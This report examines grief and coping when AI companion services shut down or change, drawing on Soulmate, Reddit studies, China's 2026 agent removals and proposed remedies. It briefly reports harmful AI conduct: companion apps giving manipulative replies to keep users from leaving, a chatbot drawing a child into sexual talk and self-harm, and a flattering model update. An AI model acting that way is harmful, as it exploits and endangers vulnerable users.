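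That week, Reddit users posted memorials and commissioned portraits of their companions. A woman known as Hilary Coyote cried all night at the news, then set up a support group on Zoom. She asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him on another app, and he said no. The day before the closure, she held a farewell ritual she had made up.

Mike Hepp, whose wife knew about his companion Sam, set out to recreate her in another app. Before Soulmate shut down, he asked Sam questions and used the answers to set up a new Sam in Kindroid, where users write backstories for their companions. In Hepp's backstory, a hurricane destroyed Soulmate's offices in Florida, and he went looking for Sam and found her inside Kindroid. "She really has picked up where we left off," he said.

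Hepp could carry over a description of Sam and some shared history, which correspond roughly to a companion's instructions and stored memories, but he could not take Soulmate's model. The new Sam's habits of speech therefore came largely from Kindroid, and Hepp himself linked the new Sam to the old one with the story about the hurricane.

Coyote let her companion's answer guide her, although the model had no information about what a move would be like. The answer might have been yes if she had worded the question more hopefully.

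### Deletion, departure or death

Jaime Banks, who studies relationships between people and machines at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure and saw a chance to study a loss as it happened. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours and posted a request on the users' forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*. In *Deletion, Departure, Death* (2024), she analysed answers that 58 users wrote in the days before and after the shutdown. Her open-ended questions covered the loss, the decisions people had made about it, and how they were coping.

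Most of the 58 users described a death, whether literal or metaphorical. The title of Banks's article gives two other ways to understand the same event, as a deletion or a departure. If Ines's companion Wren had been on Soulmate, Ines might have described a technical event (the company was wiping Wren's data on Saturday), a separation (Wren was leaving her) or a bereavement (Wren was dying).

People who called the shutdown a death still understood that their companion was a chatbot. Banks told Scientific American that her participants knew what it was, but considered their feelings about the connection real. People could also call it a death without thinking the loss was permanent. One man, who said he felt he was "losing the love of my life", hoped that his companion could come back.

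How people coped depended partly on what they thought a companion was. According to Lai's summary of the study, they might see it as a person, an idea, data, a platform or a function. Someone who thought of Wren as a character who could exist anywhere might try to "reincarnate" her on another service. For someone who thought of her as part of Soulmate, shutting down the app would kill her for good. Most participants tried to save their companion's persona and recreate it elsewhere. People often worked out with the companion what to do, as Hepp and Coyote did.

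The participants volunteered and came from a forum, which is a good place to learn how to copy a companion, so most Soulmate users may not have done the same. Syracuse University reports that a few people in Banks's sample were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught and turned to fellow users for support. Banks worries that people whose loss nobody recognises may be "going through deep grief with no support", a problem known as disenfranchised grief.

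Her study also ended too early to show how well the copies worked. A user who was delighted with a new Sam in the first week might have found the copy unconvincing by the second month.

### When the companion is still there

A shutdown gives users a date after which they can no longer talk to their companion. *After the lights go out*, a study of posts on the Chinese social network Weibo about the shutdown of an AI agent, separates the time before the shutdown from the time after. Users can save information, discuss substitutes and plan a move before the date, but afterwards they have only what they saved.

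Soulmate's users had less to hope for than people whose companions changed in an unannounced update, but they knew what had happened. After an unannounced update, people have had no time to prepare and have no clear ending, so Ines could open the app every day to check whether the old Wren was back.

Keeping a companion available does not necessarily make a change less painful. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when companies changed or ended people's AI companions. In 11 cases the company withdrew the companion altogether, either by closing the service, as with Soulmate, or by removing a particular character or model.

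The researchers judged whether each event removed or severely restricted something that had sustained the relationship, a change they call relational discontinuity. All 11 withdrawals did, but so did 11 events in which the service continued, including all five in which a company restricted what users could say, request or roleplay.

For 19 of the 30 events, Do and colleagues also analyzed the language of 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments written between 90 days before and 14 days after each event. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased as soon as a disruption began, and grief-related language became more emotionally intense. Several signs of distress rose more when relational discontinuity was high or when the company provided no help with the transition. Both were true of Soulmate's closure. The company gave what the researchers considered adequate notice, but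 no qualifying help, such as a way to export conversations or a refund.

These results suggest that users suffer when they lose what they valued in a companion, even if they can still open the app. They do not show whether a shutdown hurts more than a change, because the events with high relational discontinuity include both. The two are also hard to compare because the list of events leaves out any updates that users took calmly. A shutdown qualified automatically, but a change that left the companion available qualified only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction.

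### Posts about endings in five communities

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how users of several services made sense of losing or leaving a companion. On 7 January 2026 they retrieved 830,448 posts from five Reddit forums. After they excluded deleted, removed and empty posts, 307,717 remained. About 84 percent of these came from the Character.AI forum and 13 percent from Replika's. The two forums specifically about AI relationships supplied less than 2 percent.

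Two of the researchers independently read the same 500 randomly chosen posts and agreed that 50, or 10 percent, discussed an ending. Given the sample size, the true share is probably about 8 to 13 percent. The researchers defined an ending broadly, to include updates and shutdowns, users' own decisions to delete an app or cancel a subscription, and mishaps such as a lost phone or a failed payment. The share of posts about grief must therefore be smaller than 10 percent.

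To find more of these posts, the researchers first searched for words such as "goodbye" and "shutdown", but this missed people who described a loss indirectly. They then used GPT-5-mini to pick out candidates. Among the 500 posts they had already read, the model flagged 68, 41 of them correctly, and missed nine others. In the full collection it flagged 86,551 posts, or 28 percent, about twice the rate at which it flagged posts in the sample. That total is a poor estimate of how many posts discussed an ending. If the 10 percent rate found by hand in the sample holds for the full collection, about 31,000 posts did.

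The model's mistakes matter less for the rest of the study, because its findings rest on posts that people read. The researchers started with 200 random candidate posts, discarded the irrelevant ones and labelled the rest line by line. In later rounds they mixed random posts with searches for exceptions, such as people who described their companion as a tool but were heartbroken to lose it. They stopped after about 800 posts, when they had found nothing new in two rounds in a row. This approach, called grounded theory, is good for discovering different kinds of experience, but it cannot show how common each one is.

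### Five things that vary between users

Poonsiriwong and colleagues identified five ways in which people's accounts of an ending differ. The table illustrates each with two imaginary posts by Ines.

| What varies | Ines might write | Or she might write |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the companion is separate from the technology | "This app is ruining Wren, so I'm moving her." | "Wren was that model. Without it there's no Wren." |
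| Where the change happened | "They've gagged her." | "She's gone cold on me." |
| Whether it seems final | "Has anyone found a fix?" | "We had a lovely year." |
| How human the companion seems | "I miss her so much." | "It's worse at chatting now." |
| Who ended it | "They took her from me." | "I deleted the app last night." |

Many users thought of their companion as separate from the technology that ran it. One wrote of a companion that had started on GPT that "he's running in Kindroid." Others saved chat logs and descriptions to transfer a companion's "essence" to a new service. Some also distinguished the companion from the model, and when replies became generic, they felt that the standard chatbot had interrupted, much as Replika users had blamed Luka for "nanny messages."

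A small minority rejected this separation. One person with an AI family on GPT-4o concluded that GPT-5 would inherit the family's memories, but "they wouldn't be the same beings".

People who blamed the company tended to think their companion was intact but trapped, and they asked others how to get around the restrictions. People who thought the companion had changed were more likely to look back on the relationship, since they saw nobody left to rescue. They also rarely discussed reversing the change. Some described it as a breakup, in which trying to fix the companion would mean overruling its decision to leave.

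Users who thought a loss was reversible kept looking for help and trying again, while those who thought it was final tended to reflect on it and move on, sometimes to another companion. Their metaphors weren't a reliable sign of which they believed, because some people wrote about a death and then described a "reincarnation" on Google's Gemini.

The researchers used names, pronouns and words like "partner" or "soulmate" to judge how human a companion seemed to its user. Posts with a lot of this language were often full of grief. People who wrote about the chatbot more as a tool were usually just annoyed and seldom called the change permanent.

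Fewer posts came from people who had ended the relationship themselves. They asked for less help and wrote more as though the matter was closed. One user had realised while talking to a companion that they were transgender, and ended the relationship to live more fully offline. In a farewell to the forum, they admitted that leaving hurt.

### Trying to fix it and choosing to leave

One user in the study had archived conversations, letters and memories with a companion. The user would load them into a chatbot, and the companion would seem to be back for a while. Then, in the user's words, "she will glitch, and die again". The user called this an addiction and a "cyclical sequence of pain", but could not stop.

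Such a cycle could continue because the archives contain enough to bring back familiar phrases and shared stories. Each attempt partly succeeds, which gives users a reason to adjust something and try again, and a better model might also come out next month. But users then feel each failure as a new loss.

Another user decided to leave and worked out "hard rules" with a non-romantic AI assistant. The rules were not to reopen the chat, send one last message or look for a replacement character. The user badly wanted to break them but didn't, and said the most important thing had been not to stay alone with the experience. Following the rules prevented the kind of partial success that had kept the first user trying.

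These two people are unusually articulate, and neither fits a type perfectly. The first already understood that the companion "isn't real" and would fail again, so they probably didn't believe the loss was reversible in any ordinary sense. Choosing to leave doesn't guarantee peace either. Poonsiriwong and colleagues open their paper with a married father who deleted an app because he was spending too much time in a fantasy with a female knight who protected him. Afterwards he felt empty and "broken".

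Most of Banks's participants tried to rebuild their companions, and Hepp seemed content with the result, so trying to rebuild need not become a trap. At the other extreme, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a "transferable withdrawal", in which someone avoids every chatbot after one has failed them. Such people would probably leave the forums too, so a study of posts would underestimate their number.

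### Why the patterns are only associations

Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that certain explanations of a change and certain reactions to it tend to appear together. They write that how users explain a change "systematically" determines how they feel and cope, but their evidence doesn't show that one causes the other.

The researchers often had to infer a belief and a behaviour from the same words, which makes a link between the two almost guaranteed in those cases. When Ines asks whether anyone has found a fix, her question is both a request for help and the main evidence that she thinks the change is reversible. The researchers acknowledge part of this problem, noting that requests for help made people's beliefs about finality fairly clear, but that they often had to guess those beliefs from posts looking back on a relationship.

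Someone who casually called a chatbot "it" for months may also start writing "she" and "my soulmate" because they are grieving. To find out whether the grief or the human-like language came first, researchers would need posts from before the change.

How much users grieve could also affect whether they see the loss as final, rather than the reverse. Someone who badly misses a companion may believe it can be fixed because the alternative is unbearable, while someone who has already recovered may find it easy to call the loss final. People who choose to leave probably also differ from the start, since they may have more friends or have been losing interest for months. If so, letting other users end the relationship themselves would not necessarily leave them as calm.

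The researchers also argue that users' interpretations explain their reactions better than the technical event does. This is plausible when two people go through the same update and only one grieves, since the update can't explain the difference. But Do and colleagues found that reactions also varied with the kind of event. An update that removes something central to many relationships may upset a forum's users more on average, even if their individual reactions still differ widely.

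An experiment could separate these explanations better. A company that had to make a change could clearly tell a randomly chosen group of users that the change was permanent and give the rest its usual vague notice. If the first group spent less time on failed attempts to repair their companions and felt better two months later, believing it was final would probably have made the difference.

### How well theories of grief fit

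After finding these patterns, Poonsiriwong and colleagues used theories of grief to interpret them and to design planned endings for companions, but they did not test the theories. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues, who reviewed 14 studies of people who had lost or might lose a companion, are also cautious. They say the reactions have "descriptive similarities" to breakups and disenfranchised grief, which does not show that the same psychological process is at work.

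The psychologist Pauline Boss's theory of ambiguous loss, or loss without a clear ending, fits a changed companion well. It helps explain why people keep trying to repair the companion, since they cannot confirm that it is gone.

Soulmate is a weaker example of ambiguous loss, because its users knew the closure date and could see afterwards that the app no longer worked. They might still think about their companions every day, but people also do that after an ordinary death. The ambiguity returned when someone made a copy and had to decide whether it was the same companion. If uncertainty prolongs grief, people should recover faster from a clear shutdown than from an unexplained update, unless they try to recreate the companion. Neither Banks's study nor the Reddit studies followed people long enough to test this.

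The theory also fits the user with the archives less well than it first appears, because this person had little doubt about what had happened. The pain came from repeatedly recreating the companion and losing it again, which is quite different from waiting for news of a missing relative.

Stroebe and Schut's dual process model describes how people adapt to bereavement by moving back and forth between two concerns. In loss-orientation, they confront the loss, for example by crying, remembering or trying to make sense of it. In restoration-orientation, they attend to changes in their lives, such as new tasks, roles and relationships. "Restoration" here means rebuilding one's own life, so it would not include restoring an old chatbot.

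Poonsiriwong and colleagues preferred this model to the five stages of grief, which suggest steady progress towards acceptance. They also did not use theories that encourage a continuing bond with the dead, because they feared these could reinforce dependence on a companion. That may be a sensible reason for a designer to avoid those theories, but it is not evidence about how users grieve.

The user with the hard rules fits the dual process model fairly well. They wrote at length about the loss and also built up support from other people. The researchers interpret repeated repairs as being stuck in loss-orientation. That interpretation is less convincing, because someone who reloads an archive every night may be trying to undo the loss to avoid facing it. Hepp is even harder to place. If the Sam on Kindroid is a new companion, Hepp has started a new relationship, which would count as restoration.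 If she is the same Sam, as he says, he may feel he has little to mourn.

The model describes how people's attention shifts over time, but a single Reddit post captures only one moment. Researchers could test the model by asking people each week, for several months after a shutdown, how much they had focused on their companion and how much on the rest of their lives. If the model is right, those who alternate between the two will adapt best. If people who focused only on the rest of their lives did just as well, that would be evidence against applying the model to the loss of a chatbot.

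## China, July 2026: companions removed as new rules took effect

National rules for AI companions and similar services took effect in China on 15 July 2026. That month, two of the country's large chatbot services, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed the characters that many users had treated as partners, friends or relatives. Chinese apps call these characters agents (智能体). Each had its own personality, way of speaking and memory of past conversations, and users could write their own or choose one made by someone else.

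### What the rules require

Five government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the interim measures on 10 April 2026. The Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所 published a translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The measures cover services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction with an AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants, and teaching and research tools are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. Read literally, the measures could exempt a general assistant when it edits spreadsheets but cover it when someone confides in it every night. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) said of the draft that much would depend on whether it applied only to companions or to almost all chatbots, and the final wording leaves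 part of that question open.

Article 8 forbids companies from excessively pandering to users and inducing emotional dependence or addiction in ways that damage users' real relationships. Article 10 also forbids companies from making it a goal of their service to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Neither article bans attachment itself, but a company that can see only a user's chats would find it hard to tell whether the user's friendships are suffering.

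Article 14 of the rules bans companies from offering minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or other virtual intimate relationships. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Adults may have a virtual partner, but the company must remind them that they are talking to an AI and prompt them about the time after every two hours of continuous use.

A company that ends a service must tell users in advance or, if it can't, promptly publish an announcement. Article 20 sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might be enough. Users have a right to copy and delete their chat records, but companies have no explicit duty to help them move a companion elsewhere.

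### Why regulators stepped in

An official from the Cyberspace Administration cited concerns about mental well-being but acknowledged that human-like AI could be useful in education and elderly care, according to CGTN (2026). There had already been serious cases involving children. 每日经济新闻's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026) cites a 2025 report about a chat app that drew a 10-year-old girl, who had told the chatbot her age, into sexual conversations and induced her to cut her wrists.

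Chen Zihan argues in *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (法治日报, 2026) that messages that are acceptable individually can together amount to emotional manipulation, so regulators also have to look at how a company designs the interaction. For example, no censor would object to a companion that says "I'm always here", but a lonely user who hears it forty times a day may stop calling anyone else. Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted by Sixth Tone, also warned that psychological dependence on such services could weaken people's social skills.

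These are good reasons to regulate companions, but weaker reasons to suddenly take one away from an adult who already depends on it. The measures do not require sudden removal.

### Which services closed, and with what notice

Doubao and Qwen were the largest news, but other services also closed or cut back that summer.

| Service | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miaoshi, NetEase Cloud Music's companion app | 16 June | 14 July | 28 days |
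| Similar agents on Tencent's Yuanbao | Not reported | 30 June | Not reported |
| Doubao's agents | 3 July | 15 July | 12 days |
| Qwen's agents | 3 July | 15 July, or 10 July for some | 12 days or less |

Qwen's messages gave different shutdown dates. 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026) reports that one notice gave 15 July for the whole agent service, while another gave 10 July for human-like and user-made agents. Anyone with a companion on Qwen may therefore have had only about a week.

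Some users saw a warning in the apps the day before the public announcement, according to 钛媒体's *那些赛博“失恋”的年轻人*. But users could have missed it. 吕 (2026) found in *豆包、千问同步下线智能体功能，网友不满平台动作“一刀切”* that by 4 July the relevant pages in both apps no longer showed the notice.

Doubao told users to save what they wanted by taking screenshots or exporting text through its sharing function. After the closure, they could still view old conversations until 15 October, when the company planned to process the data under its privacy policy. IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) reports that Doubao also suggested making a new agent on Maoxiang, another ByteDance app. Qwen likewise recommended that users copy, screenshot or export their conversations, but warned that they would lose access once the service ended.

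Press accounts of these notices don't include the number of affected users. An industry source told 吕 that the general chatbot services hosted a huge number of user-made agents, but one person may make several and never return to any of them. The number of people who lost a companion can't be reliably estimated.

### Did the companies have to do it?

The new rules almost certainly don't forbid adults to have AI companions. The ban on virtual partners applies only to minors, and the measures explicitly encourage companionship services for older people. ByteDance also kept human-like agents on Maoxiang and on Coze, its tool for building agents. It is unlikely to have sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang if it thought the law banned AI companions for adults.

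Both companies attributed the closure to a "product function adjustment", but the timing makes the new rules a much better explanation. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told 每日经济新闻 that the main reasons were the cost of complying and uncertainty about the legal limits. People disagree about what counts as emotional interaction, and a company may prefer to close a feature rather than risk breaking the rules.

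The fines are small for companies of this size, at most 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) even when someone is harmed. But regulators can also order a company to suspend new registrations or stop the service. Moving companions from Doubao to a specialised app probably reduces the risk to ByteDance's main chatbot and makes the agents easier to check.

Some users suggested identity checks instead of closure. These would have helped keep children away from virtual partners, but the rules on dependence also protect adults, so the companies would still have had to monitor millions of private conversations or accept some legal risk. 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) quotes a researcher, Huang Wenhong, who describes the rules as guardrails and expects custom agents to continue with more review before publication. The rules gave the companies a strong reason to remove the companions, but removal was still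 the companies' choice, much as Luka chose to restrict Replika far beyond what Italy's order required.

### A goodbye that went unsent

In August 2026, ifeng published interviews with more than ten people in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"). The article doesn't name the platforms they used. Reporters looking for stories of lost love will mostly find people who have one, rather than people who tried an agent twice and forgot about it, so the interviews cannot show how common grief was.

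Cheng Yu, who is under 30, runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. Early in 2026 a well-known chain opened next door, and on her worst days she had fewer than five tables of customers. She began asking an AI for business advice, then told it how tired and discouraged she was. Later she chose a ready-made agent, Ai Rui, who was considerate and slightly controlling. She was moved most by the app showing him as "typing" whenever she wrote. She knew this was a standard setting, but it made him seem like he was always there.

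That detail supports both her case and the regulators'. The display comforted a woman who had ended her last relationship partly because her boyfriend took hours to answer. It also encouraged the illusion that somebody was waiting, and she came to depend on it.

Cheng knew the closing date but was too busy to think about it. On the last evening she asked Ai Rui what they should eat, and he replied that he wanted her beef stew. She told him to wait for her to come home. The message failed to send, and a red exclamation mark appeared with a notice that the agent no longer existed. She stared at the phone for a few minutes and went out.

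She decided not to recreate Ai Rui or join the protests. A month later she was still so distracted that she cut her hand while chopping vegetables, and at night she read their old conversations until she fell asleep. She had accepted that he was gone, but she had told nobody about the relationship, so her grief was disenfranchised, meaning that others did not acknowledge it.

Another user, Zhan Wei, did not learn of the closure until three days afterwards, despite the twelve days' notice. A relative had just died, and she opened the app hoping to talk about it.

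Losing a companion could also revive grief for a relative. 澎湃新闻's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes agents modelled on relatives and calls their removal a "second parting". Luo Mengmeng avoided her "grandfather" on the day before he went offline, and compared herself to someone afraid of injections who looks away from the needle. People like her may have been grieving for the agent and the relative at once, and the two griefs would be hard to separate even in a careful interview.

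### Moving "Jianwen"

Yezi, another of ifeng's interviewees, had modelled her agent on a former boyfriend, Jianwen, copying his appearance and voice. The agent would stay up all night with her, which the real man's job had never allowed. In July, she and the agent took a text-based trip around the world, visiting a Norwegian fjord, an island in the Seychelles and a game reserve in Kenya. She called the trip the last thing they could do together before their world collapsed.

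The day after the notice appeared, she paid to export 35,000 messages. She condensed them into a few thousand characters of essential memories, and within days she had connected a model to another roleplay application.

The new Jianwen had no sense of time. He could no longer remind Yezi to go to bed or keep her company late into the night. He also didn't seem to have a life of his own anymore, so they talked only about hers. She was happy anyway, because he was still there.

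She may have been easier to satisfy than most, since the old Jianwen had forgotten things every two or three days and needed reminding, and he was already an imitation of somebody else. Some of the people ifeng describes refused to move because they believed the agent would not be the same even with all its data.

Xiaojing, a graduate student, had less success. She had talked for 673 days to an agent based on her favourite game character, but another user had created it, and she could not take any of the conversations with her using the platform's transfer method. She wrote out the agent's personality by hand for a different chatbot. Its replies were incoherent, and she gave up.

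### Why a chat log is not a companion

The first obstacle was getting the text out, because the platform offered no bulk export. People had to take screenshots or select messages by hand. At two seconds a message, copying Yezi's 35,000 messages would have taken more than 19 hours. The right to copy one's records is much less useful if the company makes copying this slow.

The next difficulty is fitting a long relationship into a model's input. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and longer inputs cost more. If Yezi's messages averaged 30 characters, they total about a million characters, and a 5,000-character summary would be 0.5% as long. Summaries also tend to preserve facts better than a way of speaking. A summary will keep "He tells me to take my sleeping pills", but perhaps not how he used to say it.

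More text would not solve everything, because the old model doesn't transfer with it, as when Mike Hepp moved Sam from Soulmate to Kindroid. Suppose Ines moves a year of conversations with Wren to another service. The new model can mention the museum and copy "Come here, big hug". But when Ines brings up something that isn't in those conversations, such as that she now dreads going to work, the new model has to generate its own reply, and its own tendencies will influence whether it comforts her, jokes or offers five tips. Training a model further on the conversations could bring its style closer to Wren's, but most people have neither the skills nor access to the original model.

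The software around the model matters too. A language model has no clock, so Jianwen's lost sense of time may mean only that the new application did not add the hour to each message. That would be fairly easy to fix, but a voice can be harder to replace. Zhan Wei had spent three days adjusting her agent's personality and speech, down to whether the end of a particular word rose or fell, and she mostly talked to it by phone on her way home.

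Three days before the closure, Xue Hanlin, a graduate student at Peking University, released his own export tool for free. More than 200 people saved the tutorial, and dozens commented about agents they had brought back. Their reports are encouraging, but people whose copies disappointed them had less reason to comment.

### Complaints and the property argument

Users had filed nearly 1,000 complaints on consumer platforms by mid-August, according to ifeng. They also boycotted the suggested transfer methods and gave replacement apps bad reviews. One man sent half a kilogram of cow dung to the address of a platform's founder. Some of Doubao's first paying customers wrote and called to demand that it keep the agents, and 新莓's *AI恋人，集体失联背后* (2026) reports that refunds were not their main concern. This looks more like grief than ordinary disappointment, by the rough test of whether a substitute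 would help.

ifeng also reports that some users sued, but names no court or case. Supporters were copying unverified news of "lawsuits" from one comment section to another, so it is unclear how many suits there were or what they claimed. The platforms had not publicly responded to the protests by the time the article appeared.

Many protesters insisted that they were not emotionally dependent on their agents and were defending their "digital intellectual property". They had good reason to say this, because the new rules treat emotional dependence as a harm and admitting to it could have strengthened the case for removal. Several interviewees had also met with contempt when people learned about their companions, and one woman's mother thought she was delusional. Someone who had spent days writing a character may have made the property argument sincerely, but it is poor evidence that the protesters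 were not grieving. *付费“复活”AI恋人* (封面新闻, 2026) describes others openly posting their last conversations in mourning on 19 August, the Chinese festival of lovers.

This could work better as a legal argument for some users than for others. Yezi could point to her own descriptions and messages. Cheng had picked a ready-made character, and Xiaojing's agent was another user's version of a game character, so neither had an obvious claim to have created her companion.

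Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed about companion robots in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), says that "data belongs to the user" expresses a value but is not a precise statement of the law. Users have rights over their personal information, but model parameters that a company lawfully developed do not simply belong to an individual user. If the same reasoning applies to chatbot apps, Yezi might have a good claim to a usable copy of her 35,000 messages with Jianwen, but a much weaker claim to the model that wrote Jianwen's half.

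## What companies and lawmakers could do

Yezi could save her conversations with Jianwen, but not the model that generated his replies. Other remedies are also partial, because a user can lose several things at once when a company changes or ends a companion. The table shows what five common proposals would do for Ines if Wren's company retired the model.

| Remedy | What Ines would get | What she would still lack |
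|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Time to say goodbye and save her conversations | Wren, after the closing date |
| Continued access | Wren as before | Any assurance that the access will last |
| Export of memories | A record of the relationship and material for a copy | The model that wrote Wren's replies |
| Release of the weights | A model that nobody can withdraw | Wren's instructions and memories, and a powerful enough computer |
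| A designed farewell | A clear ending | Wren |

### Advance notice

Advance notice spares people the shock of finding a companion gone and gives them time to act. Mike Hepp, for example, used Soulmate's final week to question his companion, Sam, and rebuild her elsewhere. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said in August 2025 that suddenly removing ChatGPT's old models had been a mistake, according to the Daily Dot.

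In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Its five retirement announcements in 2026 gave 60 to 62 days' notice, whereas users of Claude Opus 3 had 189 days in 2025. Anthropic also publishes the earliest date it might retire each current model, such as 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Someone choosing a companion might find that date more useful than a later warning, because they would see it before they became attached.

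But Anthropic wrote these terms for developers. It emails customers who use a model through its API, and the dates do not apply to the Claude app. A person who talks to Claude in the app every evening would have to look for the notice.

A warning alone may not be enough, since Do and colleagues found that several signs of distress rose more when a company gave no help with the transition.

Giving users notice costs a company little, since the main expense is running the old model for a few more weeks. But a notice period would also delay the removal of a dangerous update. If OpenAI had owed users 60 days' notice in April 2025, it would have had to keep the flattering version of GPT-4o running until late June. Any promise of notice therefore needs an exemption for urgent safety problems, which a company could be tempted to overuse.

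Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that companies make the handover slower by running the old and new models side by side for a while. They also propose "sunset modes", in which the companion mentions the coming change. Character.AI took a slightly similar approach when it withdrew open-ended chat from users under 18. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), it capped their use at two hours a day and phased out their access. Young users still flooded forums with panic and grief about losing "the only 'person' who listens", though a sudden ban might have been worse.

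### Continued access to the old version

This is the only remedy that gives users back what they are asking for, and both Luka and OpenAI resorted to it after protests.

Anthropic has kept one model, Claude Opus 3, available after formally retiring it. All paying users can still choose it in the Claude app, and developers can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company picked this model partly because many people were fond of its character, which Anthropic describes as sensitive, playful and prone to philosophical monologues. The company has not promised to do the same for any other model.

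Anthropic says it cannot keep every model available because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. Commenters on *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted this. One expected most of the cost to come from answering millions of users, so an old model that few people use should be cheap to run. Another pointed out that OpenAI offered about a hundred models to developers.

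Both sides could be right, because some costs depend on use and others do not. Suppose a company pays $1 million a year to keep an old model ready and another $50 for each person who uses it. The cost per person is $60 with 100,000 users and $1,050 with 1,000. The few people who stay to the end are the most expensive to serve, and they are probably also the most attached. The company could charge them the full cost, but they would then pay a high price for something they feel unable to give up.

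One LessWrong commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time, mainly for the models' sake. This could be a poor compromise for users. The person who kept reloading an archived companion described each failure as another death, and Ines might go through something similar if a company switched Wren on for one week a month.

Restricting an old version to its existing users seems more promising. Luka did this with Replika, so people who had already lost a partner could return, and nobody new became attached to a version the company wanted to leave behind.

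### Export of memories

Companies could let users export their conversations, which would preserve the history they share with a companion. Companies already store the text, so providing it should cost little, but a file of a year's private conversations creates a privacy risk for anyone who shares a laptop.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend open, readable formats so that people can keep a meaningful record and make sense of what happened. Many users instead want the file to rebuild the companion, which requires more than a transcript. Ines would also need her own instructions, the notes the software had saved about her, and preferably the time of each message.

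Reading old conversations might be like looking through a photograph album, but loading them into one chatbot after another can become the cycle of repair and loss that some users describe. Still, Hepp is content with the new Sam, which is a good reason not to forbid people from loading old conversations into a new chatbot.

Exports also give users some bargaining power. Wu cites researchers who argue that people who cannot take their data elsewhere are in a weaker position when a service changes its terms. If Ines could easily move Wren's history, the company would have more reason to consult her before changing Wren.

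Some users have tried to copy the model's manner as well as the history. Fortune reported in February 2026 that people were using the API to train their own version of GPT-4o on their computers, though this does not recover the original weights.

### Release of the weights

If a company published a model's weights, users would no longer depend on the company's decisions, but it could never withdraw the weights. It would also give competitors a working product, and it could not stop people from removing the model's safeguards.

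In Wu's study of the Keep4o campaign, only 3.5 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently. Most people would need another company to host it, and they would then depend on that company.

Companies could take the much smaller step of preserving model weights privately. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and describes this as "small and low-cost". Kellogg (2025) noted in *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* that Anthropic does not publish the weights. The company hopes to make past models available again but gives no date.

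The blogger thezvi, who wrote the LessWrong post, called the commitments better than anything he had seen from other AI companies, and said that practical ways to preserve access were still needed. Preserving a model without access could comfort a grieving user by keeping open the possibility of a return, but it also makes the loss more ambiguous. Ines might find it harder to stop waiting if she knew that Wren's model was intact on a disk.

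### A designed farewell

A farewell gives users a clear ending. Hilary Coyote had to invent her own ritual before Soulmate closed, and Cheng Yu's last message to Ai Rui failed to send. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found no major companion platform that had deliberately designed an ending.

Some apps have instead made it harder to end a conversation, and companies that profit from longer conversations have little commercial reason to make it easier. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) describes research in which five of the six companion app companies studied used manipulative replies when users said goodbye, such as ignoring the goodbye or implying that the user needed the chatbot's permission to go. Each of the six tactics tested kept people chatting longer than an ordinary reply did, although some participants felt angry, guilty or creeped out.

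Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew up four design principles and illustrated them with mock-ups of an app.

| Principle | Problem it addresses | Example from the mock-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Closure, not ambiguous loss | Users cannot tell whether the companion is really gone | The companion proposes an ending, and a group ritual marks it |
| Restoration, not rumination | Users keep trying to repair the companion | The app reviews what the user has learned and invites them to "explore a new story" |
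| Practice, not artificial intimacy | Users become attached to roleplay characters | A clearly labelled roleplay mode lets the user rehearse a difficult conversation |
| Relatedness, not dependency | Users may simply move on to another AI companion | The app suggests messaging a friend and helps write the message |

The companion in the mock-ups is a cloud. The researchers chose it because clouds form and disperse, so users would expect from the start that the companion would not last.

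The researchers have not tested the principles or the mock-ups on users. They offer the designs for discussion, basing them on patterns in Reddit posts and on theories developed mostly for human bereavement. One mock-up also fits their findings poorly. People who chose to end a relationship seemed calmer about it, but in this design the companion can raise the subject first. Even a gentle suggestion that the relationship has reached its end might feel like being left, and Replika's users have already shown how easily people can mistake a scripted message for a partner's rejection.

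The designs would work best for somebody like the student in the examples, who practises on an app and then talks to classmates. They offer less to a housebound person, or to someone whose family would reject them for being gay. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge this and say they do not want to remove what may be a person's only support. Their advice to companies is easier to apply to existing companions. Before an update, a product team would work with specialists in grief and mental health to assess how users who are attached to a companion might interpret the change.

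### Preserving a companion or letting it go

Wu argues that a new version can be an old one's technical successor without replacing what people valued in it. On this view, companies should disclose major changes, provide a reasonable transition, and find a way to preserve retired models or keep them usable. It seems fair to ask this of a company that encouraged people to rely on its product and charged them for it.

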